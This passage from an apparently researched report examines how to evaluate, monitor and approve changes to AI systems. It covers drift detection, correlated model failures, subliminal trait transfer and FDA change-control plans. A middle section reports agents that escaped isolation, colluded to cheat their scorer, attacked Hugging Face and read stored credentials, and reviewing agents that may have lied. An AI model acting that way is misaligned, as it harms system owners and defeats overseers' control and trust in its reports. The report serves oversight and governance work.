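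The test set can also become less useful over time. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that a developer who keeps testing on the same data can learn its peculiarities and produce updates that do well only on that data. It helps to tell the developer only whether each update passed, because this reveals less about the data. An insurer with a fixed set of regression tests should therefore also test updates on some claims that its developers never see.

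Many companies use a language model to score the answers, and that model can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay markers. How harshly the models marked differed significantly within every pair, and no pair passed a test for equivalent agreement scores. If the insurer updates its assistant and its marker on the same day, it won't know which update caused a change in the scores. It could avoid this by having the old and new markers score the same stored answers.

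### Repeated tests and false alarms

Frequent testing causes false alarms. Suppose the insurer runs an independent test every week, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93, or 93%

Staff who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. Testing after every claim can make false alarms even more common. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a common statistical test repeated after every observation, without adjusting for the repetition, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

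A sequential test lets the insurer check the results as often as it likes while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One way to build such a test is to imagine gambling against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the assistant normally makes mistakes in 2% of claims, and the insurer worries that this might rise to 4%. It starts with an imaginary £1. Each mistake multiplies the money by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. While the true rate remains 2%, the bet is fair:

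0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

Someone who keeps making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. If the insurer raises an alarm only when the money reaches £20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, assuming the claims are independent. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when testers look at the data before deciding whether to continue. The multipliers in this bet are e-values, whose guarantee still holds in that case.

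The main disadvantage is delay. If the mistake rate rose to 4% at the start, the insurer would need to check about 400 claims, on average, before the alarm, or more if the imaginary money had shrunk before the change. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 1% would mean waiting until the money reached £100 instead of £20, which takes about half as long again. The test would also probably miss a rise to only 2.5%, because at that rate the money tends to shrink. The insurer could design the bet to detect smaller rises, but it would then notice large ones later. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay, and adds that results from language models may depend on earlier ones, which makes the statistics harder.

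*Who Drifted* tested a method based on the same principle. The method kept false alarms to the chosen rate and detected every change for which it had enough comparison data. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) added a tolerance in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, so that changes too small to matter don't trigger the alarm. In tests on toxic language and translation, their method needed hundreds of prompts to detect changes.

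### Detecting an unannounced change

These tests are easier to plan if the insurer knows when its provider has changed the model. If the provider doesn't announce changes, the insurer can save some of the model's answers and use a two-sample test to judge whether later answers probably came from the same model and settings.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. In their main trials, they gave two versions of a model 25 prompts, each with a Wikipedia passage to continue, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each version. They compared the answers position by position. The test reported a change if answers differed more between versions than within a version.

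The researchers altered models in known ways, such as storing the weights less precisely to save money or adding a hidden watermark to the text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%. It detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often, probably because that switch changes the answers very little. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps.

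In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The paper discloses that one of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. A difference doesn't prove that an endpoint is worse. Larger differences in the text were only moderately associated with larger differences in programming accuracy.

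A newer method is much cheaper. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model chooses the same word every time. Each check used five of these prompts, sent three times each. In laboratory tests on models with known changes, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Checking every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

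Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one, where the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The other seven have no such direct confirmation. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the results are weaker evidence about flagship models. The method fails when an endpoint has no suitable prompts or hides the start of the model's output.

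These tests have an advantage over checking a provider's reported version number, which may be inaccurate. They could also help outsiders check whether a model is learning continuously, although they can't distinguish learning from other changes. An alarm would give the insurer a good reason to run its regression tests, since the detector doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

### When old evidence can be reused

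The insurer can save work by finding out which part of its evidence a change affects. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates changes to the configuration from changes in how people use the system and in how testers decide whether an answer is correct. If the insurer installs a new snapshot, it has to collect new answers, but it can keep the test claims and the marking rules. If it starts to insure boats, its results for houses remain valid but provide little evidence of how the assistant handles boat claims. If it changes its policy terms, it may be able to re-mark the stored answers under the new terms without rerunning the assistant.

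In practice, people often negotiate how much to retest. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports, based on interviews, that vendors and evaluators argued about how much a product had changed and how long ago it had been evaluated. Trust between them also affected how much evidence they reused.

A more formal approach gives old evidence less weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does this for a self-driving vehicle that has operated safely in one area and moves to a similar one. In a much simplified example, if the insurer has 2,995 successful trials of an old configuration and counts each as half a trial of the new one, it needs only 1,498 new trials without a failure. But this reduction depends on the weight of one half, which the insurer would have to justify.

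*Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change*, an October 2026 preprint by Li and Chen, focuses more on recording why each piece of evidence applies. In their view, a statistical guarantee belongs to the experiment that produced it and can support another claim only through a stated premise that connects the two. If the premise is wrong, every claim that depends on it loses that support, but the original result and any independent evidence remain valid.

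Li and Chen's main example uses simulated records of how much useful life 100 engines have left. The old reporting system caps each value at 200 and divides it by 200, while the new one uses 125 for both steps. An engine with 100 units of life left therefore scores 0.5 in the old system and 0.8 in the new one. Li and Chen want to know whether the average new score is at most 0.5. They can both convert old scores to new ones and measure new scores directly.

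| Step | Available evidence | Possible average | Is it at most 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting system changes | The old average's range and 32 converted scores | 0.1866 to 0.8667 | Unknown |
| They measure 68 engines directly | 32 converted scores and 68 direct ones | 0.5956 | No |
| They withdraw the conversion | 68 direct scores | 0.4089 to 0.7290 | Unknown |
| They measure the other 32 directly | 100 direct scores | 0.5956 | No |

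After withdrawing the conversion, they have to remeasure only 32 engines. If they had kept only the average of 0.5956, they would not know which scores to replace, and might keep trusting the average or remeasure all 100 engines.

The insurer's premise might be that switching off the policy database doesn't affect how often the assistant refuses improper requests. It could then apply refusal results from tests with the database on to a configuration with the database off. If someone later disproves the premise, the insurer has to retest refusals with the database off, but its original results still hold. The same records would also help it update a written safety argument.

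Li and Chen also identify a mistake in a published method for sequential tests. If 256 people each bet £1 on a different number in a fair draw, one of them wins about £256. This is not evidence of cheating, because someone had to win. The published method lets a tester switch to the winning bet after the draw and count its winnings as evidence. In Li and Chen's version of the example, the winner of a fair draw always has about £255.75, well above the method's alarm threshold of £120. Their correction counts only what the bet gains after the tester chooses it, relative to what it was already worth.

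The framework can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. In one of Li and Chen's tests, a forged but consistent set of premises passed the check and led to a false conclusion. Their software handles only fairly simple, linear relationships between measurements. They tested it on existing records and simulated data, including income records and air-quality readings, but not on a language model whose behaviour changes after deployment. A premise such as "this adapter doesn't affect refusals" would be much harder to establish than the conversion between two reporting systems.

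Reusing evidence can also require more new inspections than starting again. In the income study, Li and Chen kept a summary of the old evidence and used it to choose which records to inspect. This took a median of 10,112 new inspections and settled 60 of 72 questions, while starting fresh took 3,584 and settled 64. When they kept the full old records, reuse settled as many questions as starting fresh but still needed more inspections, 4,352 against 3,712.

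## What risks appear only when many related models are considered together?

Separate approvals show how often each system fails, but not how many fail together. Suppose 1,000 insurers run claims assistants built on the same base model. An unusual storm leads to a similar claim at every insurer, and each assistant has a 1% chance of mishandling it. On average, ten assistants will mishandle the claim. If their failures are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 16, but a weakness in the base model could make hundreds fail at once.

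The correlation between two systems' failures, ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For N systems that each fail with probability p, the variance of the share that fails is:

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding systems shrinks (1 − ρ)/N but leaves ρ unchanged. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows how far the share typically strays from its average. With p = 1% and N = 1,000:

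ρ = 0: √(0.0099 × 0.001) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

ρ = 0.1: √(0.0099 × 0.1009) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, even a million systems would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points. By this measure, 1,000 systems with that correlation are as predictable as about ten independent ones.

A rare shared weakness is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose 1,000 assistants all fail on a kind of claim that makes up one in 1,000 claims, and each fails independently on 0.9% of the rest. Each assistant's overall failure rate is then about 1%, the same rate that testing it alone could find if the assistants had no weakness in common.

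The correlation doesn't determine the worst case, though. It would also be about 0.1 if the assistants failed on only one kind of claim in eleven, and about 11% of them failed on each claim of that kind. Roughly 110 would then fail together, not 1,000. To find out which pattern they face, testers need to give every system the same test cases and record which ones each system gets wrong, not just its pass rate.

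### How closely language models' errors match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
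| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but these similarities explained only part of the agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time.

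More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because two good models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question would appear to make the same error.

ρ measures how strongly models tend to fail together, which is different from how often they choose the same wrong answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, came closer to measuring ρ. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and recorded which tests each program failed. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. With ten ordinary tests per problem, their average score corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. This figure applies to programs that had each failed at least one test, on problems chosen for medium difficulty, so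 it would be wrong to combine it with a failure rate of 1%.

Nogueira and colleagues let five programs vote on each test. Voting raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues found the opposite, so it is unclear whether failures will become more correlated as models improve.

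Different models can also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is natural, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

Running more copies of one model may help very little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of 30 agents on numerical estimates. Combining their answers reduced the error by a median of 1.0% to 2.1% across four datasets, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 57% to 85%. The agents' individual deviations were nearly unrelated, but all the agents shared the model's usual error on each question.

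When failures are rare, even a modest correlation between models' failures can reflect a strong common influence. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives each model a hidden score that is partly common to all models, and counts an error when the score falls below a threshold. If two models each failed 1% of the time and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between their failures would be only about 0.12.

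Shared errors can affect people even when no single system looks unusual. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random (0.75²⁰). Some of this overlap is not a fault, because perfectly accurate rankings would reject the same 75% everywhere. But testing one company's model can't show how many people every company rejects because of the same mistake.

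Tests can miss shared errors too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, the marking model scored less accurate models too highly, especially those from the same company. It accepted any wrong answer that it would have given itself.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model can also acquire a trait from another model's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the teacher's output, which never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes acquired the trait anyway and gave answers such as "Purrfect!" Researchers have reported this "subliminal learning" in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

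Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student had different base models. The numbers seem to carry a pattern that affects only a closely related model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the common type of adapter. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explains the GPT results. Even if LoRA is the cause, the invented insurer would still have reason for concern, because it trains adapters.

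If the insurer used its motor adapter to write training examples for a new flood adapter, the flood adapter might inherit a tendency to overpay even if none of the examples contained an overpayment. Reading the examples would not reveal the problem, so the insurer should record which model wrote its training data and which base that model used. Because the experiments used planted traits, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

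*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, September 2026) applies population genetics, the mathematics of inheritance in groups of living things, to merged models and models that learn from earlier ones. The paper labels each claim as derived, measured or untested.

These results are derived for a simplified learner that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen items of its knowledge differ. If each generation learns only from n examples written by the previous one, diversity is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each time. With 200 examples, it would fall to about 61% of its original level after 100 generations.

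Adding m real examples to each generation stops the decline. As long as real examples are a small minority, diversity settles at about this fraction of its level in the real data:

2m / (2m + 1)

One real example per generation preserves about 67% and ten preserve about 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Preserving rare items takes far more real examples, because an item that occurs once in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000. The insurer's assistant could therefore keep most of its general knowledge but lose the ability to recognise a rare kind of fraud.

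The experiments were small. Over fifteen generations, an image generator trained on its own images went from producing 30 kinds of handwritten digit to producing only one. Adding about 10% real data preserved all 30, which was about twice the share that the simplified learner needed.

Gilestro also trained three lineages of a language model with 1.5 billion weights, each of which learned six skills over six generations. Lineages that never merged reached 80% accuracy. When each had to merge with another lineage in every generation, accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66%.

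In separate tests, merging failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, such as sorting the same list in opposite directions. Training them for longer on different tasks did no harm. Across 39 pairs of adapters, how often the parents disagreed before a merge moderately predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not detectably predict it. However, moving a pair of conflicting skills to different generations didn't change when the six-generation collapse began. Gilestro also wrongly predicted that lineages would refuse merges when their partners had little to offer.

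Most of the language-model results come from three to five training runs and measure accuracy, not safety. Gilestro has not tested in language models whether merging harms skills that depend on one another, or whether the choice of partners shapes real model populations as the theory predicts. The results support a simple check before the insurer combines two adapters, in which it gives both the same claims and compares their answers. They don't show how many generations or merges are safe.

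### What the Hugging Face incident revealed about groups

Systems can also influence one another while they run. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, found one another through a shared software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the automated scorer.

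About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A single-agent test could have revealed a willingness to break the rules, as OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult or impossible tasks did. But such a test would not have shown what the agents did for one another:

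- Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.
- Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after they had stopped running.
- One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of the work.
- Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of agents on the message board to over 90% after one confirmed a way in.

METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not check the classifications carefully. The classifiers found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The agents' failures became more correlated as they communicated, so measuring the variance formula's ρ on isolated copies would have given too low a value.

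Much of the incident was a failure of containment. The repository was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent gained administrator access to it on 26 June, when agents were already leaving messages there. OpenAI worked on that flaw, wiped the repository and restarted the experiments on 7 July, but by the next day agents were communicating through it again. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later.

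Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Effective isolation would have prevented the agents from forming a group, whatever their inclinations. But the remedies planned in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* cover alignment as well as containment, monitoring and incident response, so OpenAI evidently doesn't consider isolation sufficient.

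The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary products. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so other models may be less likely to cooperate in this way. To test this, an assessor would need to run many copies of a model at once with some shared resources, inside a stronger outer barrier.

METR's investigation also relied heavily on a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, although copies of Sol had joined the attack. METR found that these analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that they had lied.

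### A register of shared dependencies

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, August 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to finance. Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve, but the views are their own. The paper treats a shared base model as an exposure that the financial system can't diversify away. In its mathematics, the average loss in the worst cases has a lower bound that doesn't fall as the number of agents grows, much as ρ remains in the variance formula.

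A fleet register could add these shared exposures to the ordinary inventory, as the insurer's 864 configurations illustrate:

| Shared dependency | Configurations that use it |
|---|---|
| Base model | 864 |
| Payment tool | 432 |
| Current snapshot | 288 |
| Flood adapter | 96 |

The insurer could use these counts to sort its dependencies into tiers. The base model would be in the top tier, and the payment tool might be too, because mistaken payments are expensive. If a regulator combined the registers of many firms, it could discover that 1,000 insurers rely on one base model, which no insurer could learn from its own records. SR 26-2 doesn't require a US bank to keep such a register for generative or agentic AI, because it excludes both.

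Segmentation divides a fleet so that a fault or an attack can't easily spread. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that it limits contagion but does not remove shared exposure. If every segment uses the same base model, all of them can fail on the same claim without contact between them. They add that separating the segments technically may not be enough if one agent can persuade another to act, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

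Using different base models reduces the shared risk only if the models fail separately. Suppose half of the 1,000 assistants use one base and half use another, and each base has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that disables every assistant built on it. If these faults are independent, all 1,000 assistants fail together on about one occasion in a million. If half of each model's faults also affect the other model, they all fail together on about one occasion in 2,000.

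Supplier names are a poor guide to whether models are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that suppliers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base model and use the same tests. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions both missed. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. A register could list such models as separate dependencies when they are in effect almost the same.

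Nagaraj and Lee's strongest conclusion is that monitoring and intervention can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible, but it also assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. That assumption is false if the insurer holds every large payment until a person approves it, unless the approval itself counts as prevention. All their numerical parameters are illustrative, and they describe calibration to real data as the central open problem. Their argument is a good reason to record and limit shared dependence, but it doesn't show how many firms can safely use one model.

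### Common repairs and the cost of diversity

A common base also lets one repair reach many systems. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT without asking each user to install a correction. If the 1,000 insurers used 100 different base models, a similar fault might need 100 separate repairs, and some suppliers might never find it.

This advantage is greatest for hosted models. A developer can't repair weights that other people have downloaded, and an adapter trained on the old base may not suit the corrected one. A bad repair also reaches everyone, so a developer has reason to release repairs gradually even when the fault is urgent.

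A more diverse set of models requires more testing. If the insurer added a second base model with three snapshots and its own eight adapters, the smallest test plan that covers every pair of settings would grow from 27 configurations to 54. At 2,995 trials per configuration, the total would rise from 80,865 trials to 161,730.

Diversity can also make the results worse. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from one model solved 94% of problems, while mixed groups solved 91%, even though the mixed groups achieved more of the possible gain from voting. The mixed groups probably scored lower because stronger models supplied more of the single-model groups. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, but the best model alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly,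 but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made them hard to outvote.

The extra cost is easiest to justify where a shared failure would do serious damage before anyone could repair it. The insurer might use one base model for its assistant and another to check large payments. The second model would catch only mistakes it doesn't share with the first, so the insurer should choose it by comparing both models' errors on the same claims, even if that means rejecting a model from a different supplier.

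## Can a regulator approve changes before they are made?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical software in advance. A company that sells an AI device normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

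FDA finalised its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) and reissued them under the same title in August 2025. The current edition keeps the same three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. It also includes a decision flowchart and worked scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

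The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. In the 2024 edition, FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the agency to seize it or seek an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects afterwards. It also states how often the changes will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. Changes that may qualify include:

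- retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy
- accepting images from more equipment, such as another make of scanner
- improving performance for a particular group of patients whom the device already serves

Each change must be specific and testable, maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and keep the device within its intended use. The plan leaves out changes too small to need FDA's permission, which the company records in its own quality system.

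In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The protocol sets the pass marks in advance and requires the test data to be kept from the developers. FDA expects the tests to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces, which helps prevent small losses in performance from adding up.

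The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. Adding more changes makes this harder because there are more combinations to assess. FDA recommends limiting the number of changes, though it cites efficient review as the reason.

### A fracture detector retrained every quarter

Suppose a company sells software that reads wrist X-rays and flags possible fractures for a radiologist. Its plan allows it to retrain the model every quarter on new X-rays. The test set is fixed at 2,000 X-rays, 500 of them with fractures, from hospitals that supply no training data. The developers never see these images and learn only whether each version passed.

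The plan sets a minimum sensitivity and specificity. It also allows sensitivity in each age group to fall no more than 3 percentage points below that of the version the FDA authorised.

| Measure | Limit | Authorised version | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all ages | At least 90% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Specificity, all ages | At least 85% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
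| Sensitivity, under 16 | At least 87% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity, 16 to 64 | At least 92% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity, 65 and over | At least 87% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% |

The first update passes. It raises 15 more false alarms than the authorised version among the 1,500 X-rays without fractures, but the plan allows this. The company records the change, updates the labelling, tells the hospitals and releases the new version without a new submission.

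The second update has the best overall scores but fails because it misses 18 of the 120 fractures in children, compared with 12 for the authorised version. The six extra misses might be partly due to chance, but the company must still record the failure and keep the update out of service. It could repeat the test if it found a cause unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted image files.

FDA asks whether a company has criteria for rolling back an update but doesn't prescribe any. Under this plan, hospitals check 200 confirmed fractures each month, and the company restores the previous version if the software misses more than 26 of them. This would happen in fewer than one month out of 100 if sensitivity were still 92%, and in about three months out of four if it had fallen to 85%.

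In the third quarter, the developers discover that the retrained model can also detect thinning bones. It passes every fracture test, and the company wants to sell this as a feature. The feature falls outside the plan, so the company needs a new submission, however accurate the feature is. FDA gives a similar example of software that checks the position of feeding tubes and learns to detect collapsed lungs on the same X-rays.

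A change on the list can also fall outside the plan if the company doesn't follow the protocol. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers, so it needs a new submission. Amending the plan also generally requires a new submission, so the fracture company couldn't simply relax the limit for children after failing it.

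### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, outline the plan and report an update made under it. The team includes people from IMVARIA, which makes the device.

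The original version used only the scan. The update added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. To pass, the new version had to:

- achieve a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%
- show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than the original on each measure
- pass a comparison with the original in subgroups of patients

The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study behind the original authorisation, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The new version detected three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, differences that could easily be due to chance. It passed because the plan required only that it not be much worse than the old one.

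The 10-point margin seems generous. A fall from 41% to 31% would mean losing about a quarter of the patients the original version detected. Comparing the new version with the original also does not address weaknesses that both share. Among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, each version detected only 11.8% of those with the disease.

If a patient's lung capacity is missing, the device falls back on the original model. This happened for 29 of the 300 patients. Only eight of those 29 had the disease, so the study provides little evidence of how sensitive the updated device is without that measurement.

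Plans like this are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. FDA didn't finalise its guidance until December 2024, so the share may since have risen. The count doesn't show how much change each plan allows. Fibresolve's plan allowed a new kind of model and new inputs, a much larger change than quarterly retraining.

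The FDA says it will consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that companies set boundaries for those updates. It appears to have little experience with devices that update themselves. In late 2024, one of its officials said it had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition depends on what a change does, unlike the one-third compute threshold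 for general-purpose models.

Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The fracture company's quarterly updates could qualify if the company documented them properly. The bone-thinning feature would need a new assessment because it adds a purpose that nobody assessed.

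*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the United States leaves such rules to each sector's agency, whereas the EU has one law for all high-risk systems. This affects who reviews planned changes. The FDA examines a plan before authorising it, and outside bodies assess many medical devices in the EU. But the EU lets providers of most other high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, carry out their own assessments, so they would in effect be approving their own future changes.

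The Act requires a description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but unlike FDA, it does not require a step-by-step protocol for each change.

The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, it will be hard to know how precisely a provider must describe a change for it to count as planned. The invented insurer's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the assistant handles motor and flood claims.

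### Could general-purpose models have such plans?

A change control plan suits the fracture detector because the software has one use and can make two basic mistakes. It can miss a fracture or flag a healthy wrist, and testers can count both on a fixed set of X-rays.

A general-purpose model has far more uses, and nobody can list all the ways it might fail. OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not track sycophancy, so a plan based on those tests would probably have allowed the release. Tools add to the difficulty because the model can use them in many combinations and orders.

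In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on similar problems in medicine, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks it impractical to test every input a device might receive. It is exploring an approach closer to the training and credentialing of doctors. A device would first be tested on benchmarks for clinical knowledge, communication and safety, and the company would then have to confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions.

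Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering how to handle later changes, including updates that an outside developer makes to the underlying model. The options range from a record in the company's own files to authorisation in advance, and include change control plans. A device company can't describe in advance what its supplier will do to the next version, but it could promise not to adopt that version until it passes certain tests.

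These ideas are at an early stage, and the discussion paper is not guidance. Some of its proposals for controlling devices after release may require new legal powers, as Lenz notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Less of the evidence would then be settled in advance.

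Written answers are also harder to score than fracture reports, so companies may use another AI model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation, under the plan's protocol, of any update a company selects because of a judge's scores. This seems wise, since an update can raise those scores without helping patients. The paper notes that its proposals still need testing.

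*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) is more optimistic and treats change control plans as the main regulatory route for medical AI at every stage, from ordinary fine-tuning to agents that modify themselves. But FDA wants a plan to list specific changes, and a manufacturer can't list in advance the changes an agent will invent. A plan could instead set limits on what the agent may change, though someone would still have to show that every change within those limits was safe. FDA had not authorised any generative AI device by April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), so its success with plans for simpler devices is limited evidence that they would work for self-modifying agents.

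### A narrower plan for adapters and tools

Advance approval is much more practical if a plan covers one adapter and holds the rest of the system fixed. Suppose the insurer wants to retrain its flood adapter every quarter. Its plan specifies the exact base snapshot, instructions, safeguards and tool settings, allows no second adapter, and requires the assistant to start each claim without stored memory. Each update then creates only one new configuration.

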